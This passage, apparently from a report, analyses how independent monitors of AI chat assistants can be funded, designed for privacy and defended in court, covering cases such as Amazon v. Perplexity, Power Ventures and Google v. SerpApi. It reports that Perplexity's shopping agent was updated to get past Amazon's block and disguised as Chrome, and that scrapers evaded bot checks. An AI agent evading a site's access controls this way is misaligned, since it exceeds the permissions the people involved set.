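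Subscriptions give the maker the best reason to serve the user, but they leave out people who can't or won't pay. They also require some record of who the user is. AI Chat Shield, an extension with a paid version, sends the subscriber's email address to its server but no chat contents, according to the maker's description on Chromeboard's *Ai Chat Shield* page.

Donations can keep a tool free for everyone, but they don't prevent a change of owner. Users' donations funded AdBlock for years before its founder sold it in 2015 to a buyer he did not name. AdBlock joined the Acceptable Ads program at the same time. A charity with rules against such a sale would be safer than a private owner.

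Public money suits a tool that benefits many people who would never pay for it. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, for example, funds open-source software that others depend on. But grants usually cover a fixed period, while a monitor needs repairs for as long as the assistant keeps changing. A government may also be a poor funder for a monitor that checks how assistants answer political questions.

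Employers and schools can pay for a monitor that is free for individuals. PromptSentry, which looks for sensitive information in prompts, is "Free forever for individuals" and has a version for teams, according to Chromeboard's *Promptsentry*. The risk is that developers will build for the customers who pay. An employer mostly wants to stop staff from revealing secrets to ChatGPT, whereas a user may want to know whether ChatGPT is flattering them.

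### Safeguards in the design

If a monitor analyses replies on the user's device, its operator doesn't receive the stream of conversations that makes a monitor worth corrupting. Cheating is also easier to detect. Anyone can repeat the traffic test that Vekaria and colleagues used, and a local monitor shouldn't be sending chat text anywhere. The test reveals much less about a remote monitor, which is supposed to send chats to a server, because outsiders can't see what happens to them there.

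Several small privacy tools already work locally, according to their makers. Lab13's *Offsend* finds passwords and similar secrets in prompts on the user's device, and uses the network only for licensing, updates and an optional count of active installations. These tools check what the user types, which is easier than judging an assistant's reply. Monitoring replies locally may mean weaker detection, as the advertising experiments showed, and an update could still make the monitor send chats off the device.

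Open code lets outsiders look for such a change. However, they can't confirm that the extension in the store matches the published code unless someone can rebuild it and compare the two. The code on a user's device also may not show instructions that a server sends later, which is how the two ad blockers came to target Meta AI. Published code may also go unread. StarObject's *ChatWall*, an open-source tool that hides personal details in prompts, had three users, according to its Firefox store page.

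A maker may still want to know how often its monitor gives warnings. It can learn this without collecting chats or even reliable answers from individuals, through a method called randomised response. Each day, the user's device answers the question "Did any reply trigger a warning?" It first tosses a virtual coin. On heads it reports the truth, and on tails it tosses again and reports yes or no at random. If the true share of users with a warning is p, the expected share of yes answers is:

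q = p/2 + 1/4

The maker can therefore estimate p as 2q − 1/2. A single yes reveals little about a user, because a device with no warning still reports yes a quarter of the time. If 2% of users had a warning, the estimate would typically be wrong by about 0.9 percentage points with 10,000 users. With 100 users it would be wrong by about 9 points, which makes it useless for a small monitor. Daily reports reveal more over time, because a user with a warning every day would report yes on about three days in four. Adding noise to the totals on the maker's server gives more accurate counts, but users must then trust the maker with their true answers. Neither method stops an extension from secretly sending the chats as well.

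Outside reviewers can look for that. Mozilla checked Ad Observer's code and consent screens, and a reviewer could also test a monitor's traffic and examine its owner and funding. *Big Help or Big Brother?*, UC Davis' account of the browser-assistant study, proposes that stores label extensions with their privacy risks and ties to other companies. But a review applies only to the version the reviewer saw, and Urban VPN Proxy began copying chats through an update. Checking every update would close that gap but delay fixes, and anyone accrediting monitors would have to settle that trade-off.

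## Court rulings on entering a platform with the user's permission

The maker of a monitor can be taken to court even if the monitor treats its users' data well. AlgorithmWatch and Louis Barclay withdrew their tools before a judge had considered Facebook's complaints, so nobody knows whether Facebook would have won. US judges have decided several similar disputes, including some in which a company read or used a platform with the permission of the platform's customers and the platform objected.

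None of these cases concerned a monitor of an AI assistant. The closest is Amazon v. Perplexity, decided on 4 August 2026 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states. Its rulings bind federal trial judges in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Those judges would probably hear a case against a monitor's maker.

### What a CFAA claim requires

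The CFAA is a criminal law against hacking, but it also lets a company sue over the same conduct. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, lists what the company has to show:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. The defendant had no authorization, or went beyond the access it had.
3. The defendant obtained information by doing so.
4. The information came from a "protected" computer, a term that covers practically any computer connected to the internet.
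5. The company suffered a loss of at least $5,000 within one year.

The last three are rarely much of an obstacle for a large platform. Staff time spent investigating an intrusion can count towards the $5,000, and the cost of a few engineers can reach that amount in a week. The parties therefore argue mostly about who accessed the computer and whose permission counts.

Because the same words define the crime and the civil claim, a judge who reads them broadly to help a company also widens the range of people prosecutors could charge. In such cases, the rule of lenity favours the defendant when there is real doubt about what a criminal law means.

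### When the platform withdraws permission

Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks in one place. In December 2008 it offered $100 to users who recruited enough friends. Those who agreed let Power use their Facebook accounts to send invitations. Facebook wrote to Power telling it to stop, and blocked its IP address. Power changed its address and continued.

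In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit accepted that users' consent may at first have been enough for Power to access Facebook, but held that Power also needed Facebook's permission once Facebook had sent it a cease-and-desist letter. The judges compared Power to a man who has a friend's permission to take jewellery from the friend's safe deposit box but brings a shotgun to the bank. The bank can turn him away, and he then needs its permission as well as his friend's. The court also held Power's founder, Steven Vachani, personally liable, and Facebook eventually won about $80,000 in damages.

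In the court's analogy, the bank had a good reason to turn away a man with a shotgun, but the ruling did not depend on Facebook having a good reason. A platform could withdraw permission from a tool because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. The ruling did protect outsiders in one way. The court held that breaking a website's terms of use does not violate the CFAA unless the company has done something more, such as sending the outsider a clear order to stay out.

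### Open and closed gates

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for money. His job gave him access to the database only for police work, and prosecutors charged him under the CFAA. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access. The majority described access as a gate that is either up or down, so a person who is allowed to open a file does not exceed authorized access by opening it for an improper reason.

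ChatGPT customers who install a monitor are allowed to open their own conversations, so OpenAI could not make them guilty of hacking merely by disapproving of why they read the page's code. But in a footnote, the Supreme Court left open whether a written rule can make access unauthorized, or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

The Ninth Circuit applied the idea of gates to public web pages in hiQ v. LinkedIn. hiQ Labs collected public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter in 2017 ordering it to stop, and hiQ sued to keep its access. The Supreme Court later told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider an earlier ruling for hiQ in light of Van Buren, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ again. It reasoned that a page anyone can open has no gate, so opening it is probably not access "without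 authorization", even after the site's owner has sent a letter forbidding it.

hiQ lost anyway. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the Amazon ruling, recounts that the trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping, meaning collecting data automatically, and by using fake profiles. The case ended in December 2022 with a judgment that hiQ accepted: $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. hiQ had won on the hacking law for five years and could not continue its business in the end because of a contract.

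### Reading the page or querying the server

Of the companies in these cases, BrandTotal was the most like a monitor. It sold advertisers information about their rivals' advertising. It got the information from UpVoice, a browser extension whose users received gift cards for sharing the ads they saw on Facebook and other sites. Facebook sued BrandTotal in October 2020, the same month it ordered the Ad Observer team to stop.

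In 2022 Joseph Spero, a federal trial judge in California, ruled differently on two ways BrandTotal had collected data from Facebook. The newer version of its UpVoice extension copied information that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Spero found that this was not access by BrandTotal because, according to Ropes & Gray's summary, the extension was not communicating with Meta's servers. BrandTotal had also collected data by requesting pages behind Facebook's login, and Meta won on that part.

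An extension can cross this line without its users noticing, because it looks the same to them whether it only reads the page or also causes new requests to the platform. ProPublica's ad collector did more than read the page when it opened the menu beside each ad. A monitor does something similar if it fetches an older conversation from ChatGPT's servers without the user opening it.

BrandTotal's partial victory did not save UpVoice. Meta largely won its contract claim, and later in 2022 BrandTotal agreed to a settlement that permanently barred it from scraping Facebook and Instagram. Spero's distinction between the two kinds of collection had little authority at first, because one trial judge's ruling does not bind another, but four years later the Ninth Circuit gave it much more weight.

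### Amazon against Perplexity

Comet, a web browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has an optional agent called the Assistant that can look for products on Amazon and buy them for the user. Amazon wanted AI agents to identify themselves so that it could decide which to admit. In its complaint, quoted in the internet technology blog *Educated Guesswork*, Amazon argues that an agent inside a customer's password-protected account can put that customer at risk.

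Amazon and Perplexity had argued for months before the lawsuit. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it set up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it. Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a letter on 31 October that told it to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and threatened it with claims under the CFAA, then sued days later.

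On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, against Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she relied on Power Ventures and found "strong evidence" of a violation, since Perplexity had continued to access Amazon after receiving its letter and had sent private user data to its own servers. She barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported on 17 March.

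Under Chesney's reasoning, a remote reader would have faced serious legal risk. It too sends what it finds in a private account to its maker's server, and a provider could have made it unlawful by sending a single letter. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the Knight First Amendment Institute joined, warned the appeals court that a broad reading of the CFAA would deter journalists and researchers who use automated tools.

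### Why the user was the one who entered

Three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Their reasoning starts from how Comet works, which they took largely from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), a submission by a digital rights group that Mozilla and others joined. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a kettle:

1. Comet, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
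2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the browser sends any new request to Amazon.

The judges decided that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by using the Assistant as its tool. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is neither. The user enters Amazon's site with the Assistant's help. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the judges held that receiving screenshots and returning instructions do not by themselves count as entry.

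The judges added that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity to enter. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes Judge Milan Smith as writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

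Amazon's best reply is that Perplexity's servers choose each step, so Perplexity takes part in the access. The route of the traffic can't settle the matter alone. A thief who remotely controls someone's infected laptop never connects directly to the victim's bank either, yet few people would doubt that the thief broke into the account. Perplexity differs from the thief because the user asked for its help. The ruling therefore seems to depend both on the connection running through the user's own machine and on the user directing the work.

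A monitor that reads replies satisfies both more easily than Comet does. The user installs it for that purpose, the user's browser fetches the page, and the monitor doesn't buy or click on anything. If Perplexity did not "access" Amazon, the maker of such a monitor probably does not "access" ChatGPT.

### What the judges left undecided

The ruling does not establish that a user's consent overrides a platform's objection. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the judges never reached the question of authorization, because they found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers. *Power Ventures* therefore remains good law for companies that do access a platform's computers. The judges in that case assumed that Power had accessed Facebook's servers and considered only whether it had permission.

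The decision is narrow in other ways. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether a developer with more control over its agent might count as the one who enters the platform, and whether Perplexity could be liable under other kinds of law. Because they were reviewing a temporary order, they decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence presented so far.

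The most important limit for monitors, given in a footnote, is that the outcome does not prevent Amazon from regulating access "via private terms of service for its users". A platform that can't use anti-hacking law against a toolmaker may still ban the tool in its terms of service and enforce the ban against its customers.

Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, which FindLaw (2026) describes as a petition for a rehearing en banc, meaning before a larger group of the court's judges. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that the three judges had failed to respect the trial court's findings of fact and an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. It also argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents". MediaPost reported that the court denied the petition on 10 September, which left the August ruling in place.

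Amazon changed its approach within days. Its amended complaint, filed on 21 September, relies on contract law instead of hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with data from Perplexity's own servers. The lawsuit continues, and Perplexity could lose the protection it won if the judges relied on an inaccurate description of Comet.

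That same weekend Amazon had begun to block Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized agent broke Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. Meta had earlier made the same complaint against Power Ventures and BrandTotal, which it sued for entering its site.

### Contract claims against companies that collect data

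Unlike a CFAA claim, a contract claim applies only to someone who agreed to the terms. The platform also has to show that the terms forbid what that person did. Two cases against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells web data and tools for collecting it, show how such claims can fail.

Meta sued Bright Data for scraping Facebook and Instagram. Bright Data had held accounts on both and so had accepted their terms. In January 2024 Judge Edward Chen ruled that those terms did not forbid collecting public data while logged out, because the terms governed people's use of their accounts. Meta dropped the rest of its case the following month and did not appeal.

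This ruling is of little use to a monitor of an AI assistant, because most people's conversations are in private accounts and both kinds of reader work while the user is logged in. It might help a tester that questions an assistant without an account, where the provider permits that, but the provider could rewrite its terms to cover logged-out visitors.

X, formerly Twitter, brought a similar case against Bright Data, which Judge William Alsup dismissed in May 2024 for a different reason. X's users, not X, own the copyright in their posts. Alsup reasoned that if X could use a contract to stop everyone from copying those posts, it would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had made. In November 2024 he let X pursue the part of a revised complaint based on its allegation that Bright Data's traffic had impaired its servers.

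Alsup's reasoning could help a record pool, which copies text that the platform usually did not write for itself and may not own. But it came from one trial judge ruling on public posts, and a provider could avoid it by complaining about the burden on its computers, as X did. A reader adds almost no burden because the page has already arrived, but a tester that sends thousands of questions makes the provider run its model thousands of times, at a real cost.

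A toolmaker that has never accepted the terms still faces some legal risk. Wilson Sonsini lists claims that the Perplexity ruling left open, including anti-circumvention law, which concerns technical locks, and tortious interference, which means wrongfully disrupting someone else's contract. A provider could argue that a monitor's maker interferes by knowingly encouraging users to break their agreements. It could also claim trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property. In California, that claim requires harm to the computer system or its operation, which a tool that only reads would be unlikely to cause.

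An older case suggests that such claims can succeed. In 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets in bulk. The law professor Eric Goldman discusses the case in comments that accompany McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, and RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. He asks whether Amazon should win against Perplexity on other grounds for the same reason. A monitor whose maker doesn't relay users' requests would resemble RMG less than one that helps users evade a ban.

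### Suing over what the data reveals

A provider may sue a monitor's maker because of what the monitor found. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, published reports on hate speech on X in 2023, and some advertisers stopped spending there. X sued CCDH that July. Its contract claim was based on CCDH's scraping of posts, but it sought tens of millions of dollars in advertising revenue it said it had lost.

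Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. He concluded that X wanted to punish CCDH for its speech, and ruled that X could not use a breach-of-contract claim to recover revenue it lost because of what CCDH published. X's CFAA claim failed too, because the costs it listed were not the technological losses the law covers. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit the next month.

Breyer relied partly on California's law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation). Under this law, the defendant must first show that a claim arises from speech on a public issue. The company suing must then show, early in the case, that it has a reasonable chance of winning. If it can't, the judge dismisses the claim and the company normally pays the defendant's legal fees. This can help a small maker of a monitoring tool more than a good contract-law argument, because it shortens the case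 and shifts much of the cost to the company.

In federal court, the California law's protection applies to state-law claims, such as breach of contract, but not to CFAA claims. A tester that publishes a report on flattery in ChatGPT is plainly speaking on a public issue, much as CCDH was. That would be harder to argue for a reader that shows a private warning to one user. The law also doesn't help developers in countries without a similar one.

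### The four designs in court

The cases give different answers for the four designs, mainly because different computers contact the provider.

| Design | Whose computer contacts the provider | Closest ruling | CFAA risk for the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reader | The user's | BrandTotal, on copying data already received | Low |
| Remote reader | The user's, as long as the maker's server receives only copies | Amazon v. Perplexity | Low, in the Ninth Circuit |
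| Tester | Usually the maker's | Power Ventures | High once the provider has ordered it to stop |
| Record pool | None, if donors upload their own files | BrandTotal is the nearest, though it concerned an extension | Very low |

A local reader such as FanoutFox has the strongest legal position. It copies what the provider has already sent to the user and sends nothing to its maker, so the maker neither enters the provider's computers nor obtains information from them. The position is slightly weaker if the reader makes the page fetch more data, but that request still comes from the user's browser, and Comet did far more.

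A remote reader was the riskier of the two before August 2026, but the difference in risk under the CFAA is now small. Safety Nudges sends chat text to a server much as the Assistant sends screenshots, but the server's response only changes a label on the user's screen. The maker could still lose this protection if it asked users for their passwords or login cookies so that its server could download their chat history directly. The maker's computers would then be entering the provider's, as Power's had entered Facebook's.

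These rulings help a tester least, because its maker sends the questions from its own computers, often through its own accounts, and no user is involved. The maker has the provider's permission while its account or API key remains valid. If the provider cancels it and sends a letter, a maker who then opens another account under a different name would be repeating what Power did when it changed its IP address. hiQ offers a partial defence only where an assistant answers anyone without a login.

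A tester's design could reduce this risk. If volunteers ran a program like Wang and colleagues' in their own browsers and accounts, each volunteer would be the one entering the platform, as a Comet user is. The maker's position would then be closer to Perplexity's than to Power's, but part of the legal exposure would pass to the volunteers.

A record pool that accepts files from its donors' devices has no contact with the provider. The extension used for *The Rise of AI Companions* came close to this design, because it left the upload to the user. A pool that collects continuously through an extension is in the same position as a remote reader. Pools are more likely than readers to publish what they find, so a suit like X's against CCDH threatens them more than a CFAA claim does.

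In all four designs, the maker's own account is a weak point because it binds the maker to the provider's terms. hiQ and BrandTotal both lost on breach-of-contract claims based on terms they had accepted. A maker that repaired its monitor using volunteers' accounts instead of its own would avoid that claim.

### What users risk

If the user is the one who enters the platform, a platform with no claim against the toolmaker might pursue the user instead. Goldman raises this possibility in his comments accompanying McCarthy's account of the ruling, and he finds no easy answer. Strong contract rights for websites would expose people to liability for everyday browsing, but website owners have legitimate reasons to refuse some visitors, and the owner in this case had made its refusal clear.

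For someone with a valid account, the CFAA risk looks small. Van Buren protects a person who opens data that the account makes available, even for a purpose the provider dislikes, unless a court decides that a written rule can make that access unauthorized. The judges in the Perplexity case were also unwilling to treat shoppers as criminals. The risk grows if the provider suspends the account and the user returns under another name, because the provider has then withdrawn the user's own permission and the user can't rely on anyone else's.

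Contract law is the more practical danger. Users have accepted the provider's terms, so if those terms forbid automated reading of the page, a user who installs a monitor breaks them. The provider would gain little by suing, because one monitor causes almost no loss and a lawsuit against a customer would attract bad publicity. But it can suspend the user's account however courts interpret the CFAA, and the threat of suspension may be enough to make people uninstall the monitor.

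## Court rulings on filtering content and getting past technical locks

Even if a monitor reads a reply lawfully, its maker may be sued for what the monitor does next, such as hiding an advertisement, adding a warning under the reply or replacing a sentence it classifies as false. In Germany, a publisher has argued for more than a decade that software that changes its pages is unlawful. In the United States, one statute protects the makers of filtering tools, and another forbids tools that get past certain technical locks.

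### Axel Springer against Adblock Plus

The German publisher Axel Springer first sued Eyeo, the maker of Adblock Plus, in 2015, according to IP Helpdesk's *Copyright dispute* (2024). The free-software group FSFE (2025) reports that Springer accused Eyeo of targeted obstruction, an aggressive business practice and a violation of press freedom.

The competition-law challenge to Eyeo's ad blocker failed in 2018 at the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court. The judges reasoned that each user decides whether to install the blocker, and that Eyeo did not aim to drive publishers out of business, since it earns its fees from ads on working websites. They added that publishers could defend themselves by shutting out visitors who refused to turn the blocker off. The point about user choice would help defend a monitor, though OpenAI could cite the remark about self-defence if it shut out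 the monitor's users.

Springer then turned to copyright. It argued that its web pages are computer programs, which nobody may copy or rework without permission. The dispute depends on what happens inside the browser:

1. The browser downloads the page's HTML file and stores it in the computer's memory.
2. It builds a tree of the page's elements from the file, adds the formatting, and uses the result to draw the page.
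3. Adblock Plus changes these temporary structures to stop or hide ads.

Hamburg's higher regional court ruled for Eyeo in August 2023, finding that the blocker left Springer's file unchanged and affected only how the browser ran it. The Bundesgerichtshof set aside the central part of that ruling in *Werbeblocker IV* on 31 July 2025 because the Hamburg court had contradicted itself. It had held that the blocker touched only the running of the program, but also that it overwrote some of Springer's commands and actively changed code. The Hamburg court had also ignored Springer's argument that the browser runs on bytecode, an intermediate form of the program, which might have its own protection. The Bundesgerichtshof did not find that ad blocking infringes copyright, although the title of TCI Law's *Ad‑blockers infringing, cheat software not* suggests it did.

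To win, Springer must convince the Hamburg court that the page's code or bytecode counts as protected expression and that the blocker reworks it. Even then, Eyeo could win if the court finds that Springer lacks the necessary rights, that Springer consented to the change, that the law permits it, or that Eyeo isn't responsible for what happens in its users' browsers. Springer has already lost its claims about the first copy of the file in memory and about the page's visual design, which the Bundesgerichtshof refused to hear.

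That day, the same judges also ruled for the maker of cheat software for Sony's PlayStation Portable. The EU's highest court had held in 2024 that the software "merely changes the content of the variables" that a game places in memory, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *What is a computer program anyway?*. It also held that EU law on software copyright doesn't protect those variables. Springer replies that an ad blocker changes the code itself. If the Hamburg court accepts this, the consequences would go well beyond advertising, because extensions that translate a page or enlarge its text change the same structures. eyeo's *German court decision* attributes the delay to technicalities. No new Hamburg ruling has appeared, so the 2018 decision stands and the copyright question remains open.

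### American protection for filtering tools

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is best known for protecting platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, but section 230(c)(2)(B) also protects people who give others "the technical means to restrict access" to material that the provider or user of the tool considers objectionable. EFF's *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024) traces this provision to a disagreement in Congress in 1995. The Senate wanted to criminalise indecent material online, while the House bill's sponsors wanted parents to buy software that filtered it.

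The leading case is *Zango v. Kaspersky*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2009. Zango gave people free videos and games in return for showing them ads, and Kaspersky's security software blocked Zango's programs as harmful. Zango sued for interference with its business. The court held that the immunity covered Kaspersky, even though Congress had mostly been thinking of pornography. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that a company could use such broad protection to block a rival's product and call it objectionable.

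That dispute came ten years later. Enigma and Malwarebytes both sold security software, and in 2016 Malwarebytes began flagging Enigma's products as "potentially unwanted programs". In *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 that the immunity doesn't cover a company that blocks a competitor's software to harm competition. The lawsuit could continue because Enigma only had to allege that motive at this early stage.

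An independent maker whose monitor hides ads in ChatGPT looks more like Kaspersky than Malwarebytes. A company that also sold its own AI assistant would be in a weaker position, because OpenAI could allege that the company hid ads or answers to win customers. OpenAI could make the same allegation against even a small maker that recommended rival assistants.

Zango and Enigma also sued over how filters treated their own software. Neither company ran the platform on which the filter worked or relied on a contract that barred users from installing it. A provider suing a monitor's maker would probably run the platform and rely on such a contract.

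### Zuckerman's attempt to get an answer first

Ethan Zuckerman went to court before releasing Unfollow Everything 2.0, the successor to the extension that Louis Barclay withdrew. In his *Complaint* (2024), filed on 1 May, he asked a federal court in California to declare that Section 230 protected the tool. He argued that it restricts access to material by emptying the Facebook feed, and that users choose it because they find the feed objectionable. Its maker should therefore be immune from civil liability for releasing it. If the court disagreed, Zuckerman wanted a ruling that the tool broke neither Meta's terms nor the laws on computer access.

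Meta's terms of service were the most difficult obstacle. EFF and two other civil liberties groups argued that Congress did not intend to let a company cancel the immunity by rewriting its terms. Otherwise, every platform could ban filters by contract, and the protection would mean little. But people who accept a contract normally have to keep it, and Section 230 doesn't mention agreements between a platform and its users.

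Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley did not choose between these positions. She dismissed the case without prejudice on 22 November 2024, according to the Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, so Zuckerman may sue again. She considered the case premature because the tool was unfinished and the answer could depend on how the final version worked. Developers who want a court's approval before releasing a tool may therefore have to finish building it first, while releasing it without approval carries the risk that led Zuckerman to sue.

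Section 230 doesn't limit intellectual property law, so it probably offers no defence to a copyright claim, including one based on getting past a technical lock.

### Copyright law and digital locks

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act dates from 1998, when film and software companies feared mass piracy. It forbids people to circumvent a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, and separately forbids them to supply tools for doing so. Another part covers tools that defeat controls on copying. A company that sues over an access lock has to establish four things:

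1. The lock stands in front of a work that copyright protects.
2. In normal operation, it controls access to that work.
3. It does so with the copyright owner's authority.
4. The defendant got past it, or supplied a tool designed mainly for that purpose.

Damages range from $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If 100 people used a monitor that got past a lock ten times a day for a year, a court that counted each occasion separately would start at $73 million, even if the provider had lost nothing.

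A tool's maker can be liable under section 1201 even if the tool doesn't run on the maker's servers. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered Glider, a program that played the online game World of Warcraft while its owner was away. The game's publisher, Blizzard, used a detector called Warden to scan players' computers for such programs and block them, and Glider hid from it. The court held Glider's maker liable for supplying a way past Warden, although players did not infringe copyright by using Glider. Some other appeals courts require a connection between the circumvention and copyright infringement, which would help a monitor that only reads a page.

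Storey and colleagues proposed that ad blockers hide from websites in much the same way. If ChatGPT's page checked for extensions and refused to load when it found one, a monitor that disguised itself could face a similar claim. Reading the page would not be circumvention if no barrier blocked the monitor.

Ad blocking has already produced one such claim. In August 2017 Admiral, a company that helps publishers recover revenue lost to blockers, invoked the same copyright law to demand that EasyList remove a rule against one of Admiral's domains. Admiral said the domain was part of a system controlling access to publishers' pages. EasyList's volunteers removed the rule, so no court ruled on the claim.

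### Google and Reddit against the scrapers

Since 2025, companies have invoked section 1201 to protect systems that tell people from programs. In January 2025 Google launched SearchGuard, which sends a small test to browsers it doesn't recognise. An ordinary browser passes without its user noticing, while most automated programs fail and get no results. SerpApi, a company with about 42 staff, sells Google's search results in bulk. Google alleges that SerpApi disguises its programs as people and shares one solved test with many other machines.

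Google sued SerpApi in December 2025. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims on 20 July 2026. She ruled that section 1201 can't apply to results pages without copyrighted material, because Google's lock, SearchGuard, doesn't protect a copyrighted work there. Google may not bring that claim again. For pages that do show copyrighted images, Google hadn't alleged facts showing that the images' owners authorised the lock.

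Google named four sources of permission in a new complaint, including its licence from Reddit and its own privacy policy. *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that the judge rejected all four on 9 November. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) points out that she did not declare SerpApi's scraping lawful. She gave Google until 30 November to try again, after which the case would end for good.

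In July, the judge accepted Google's argument that disguising automated queries and sharing solved tests could amount to circumvention, which matters to monitors. SerpApi still prevailed because of what the technical lock protected and who had authorised the lock.

Reddit did better in New York with a claim about the same lock. It sued SerpApi, Perplexity and others in October 2025, alleging that they got past SearchGuard to take Reddit posts from Google's results. MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported that Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the section 1201 claims proceed at the end of July 2026.

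Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) gives Engelmayer's reasons. SerpApi had argued that a lock can't control access to text that any human visitor can read. Engelmayer compared SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition, which opens for residents and stays shut for everyone else. He thought at least some excerpts from Reddit posts were creative enough for copyright. Reddit had also described specific terms of its agreement with Google that required protection against unauthorised access, whereas Google had said little more in its first complaint than that it held licences.

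Both judges were deciding before trial whether the complaints described a valid claim, and neither ruling binds the other court. SerpApi has since countersued. According to MLex's *SerpApi accuses Reddit of monopolizing users' content in US case* (2026), SerpApi argues that users direct Reddit to distribute their posts freely, and that Reddit breaks its own privacy policy by limiting access.

An AI provider that put a similar lock on its chat pages would face the same difficulty as Google. A US appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a copyrighted work needs a human author, so a reply that the model wrote by itself probably has no copyright for a lock to protect. Users own any copyright in their questions and are unlikely to have authorised a lock against their own monitors. But a reply can quote licensed news articles, and the program that runs the chat page is copyrighted.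 A provider that learned from Google's mistakes could write permission for such a lock into its licences.

Under Engelmayer's door analogy, testers face more legal risk than readers. A reader works after the user has gained access, and sees only what the user has received. A tester that solves a CAPTCHA or imitates a human visitor to get its questions through is doing roughly what Reddit accuses SerpApi of doing. The risk for readers would rise if a provider scrambled the text on the page, since unscrambling it could also count as circumvention.

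### The exemption that AI researchers did not get

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumvention. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers asked to be allowed to get past locks on generative AI systems to study bias and other aspects of the systems' trustworthiness. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but a biased answer is not normally a security flaw.

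The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption. The Copyright Office agreed that the research was important but found that the researchers' main problem was that AI companies could close their accounts or limit their use of the service whether or not section 1201 applied. An exemption would not remove those obstacles. This reasoning suggests that asking a chatbot awkward questions doesn't ordinarily bypass a technical lock, but it doesn't help a tester whose account the provider has closed.

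The current exemptions expire in October 2027, and the round now under way must replace them by then. Supporters of an AI exemption would have a better argument than in 2024, since Engelmayer has accepted that a test for automated visitors can be a lock under section 1201. But even a generous exemption would help monitors less than it appears to, because these exemptions protect the person who gets past a lock and leave in place the separate ban on supplying tools to do so. A researcher could use a program that defeated a provider's bot check, but its developer could still be sued for releasing it to the public.

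### Hiding, labelling and rewriting

None of these three acts involves circumvention unless the monitor has to defeat a barrier first. If the page has no barrier, the legal risks come from other rules.

| Act | German copyright claim | Fit with section 230(c)(2)(B) | Likeliest complaint in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding an ad | Open until Hamburg rules | Good | The tool breaks the provider's terms |
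| Adding a warning | Avoidable if the warning appears outside the page | Doubtful, because the reply stays readable | The warning is false |
| Rewriting a reply | Open, but the reply resembles data more than code | Poor | The tool misleads users about who wrote the text |

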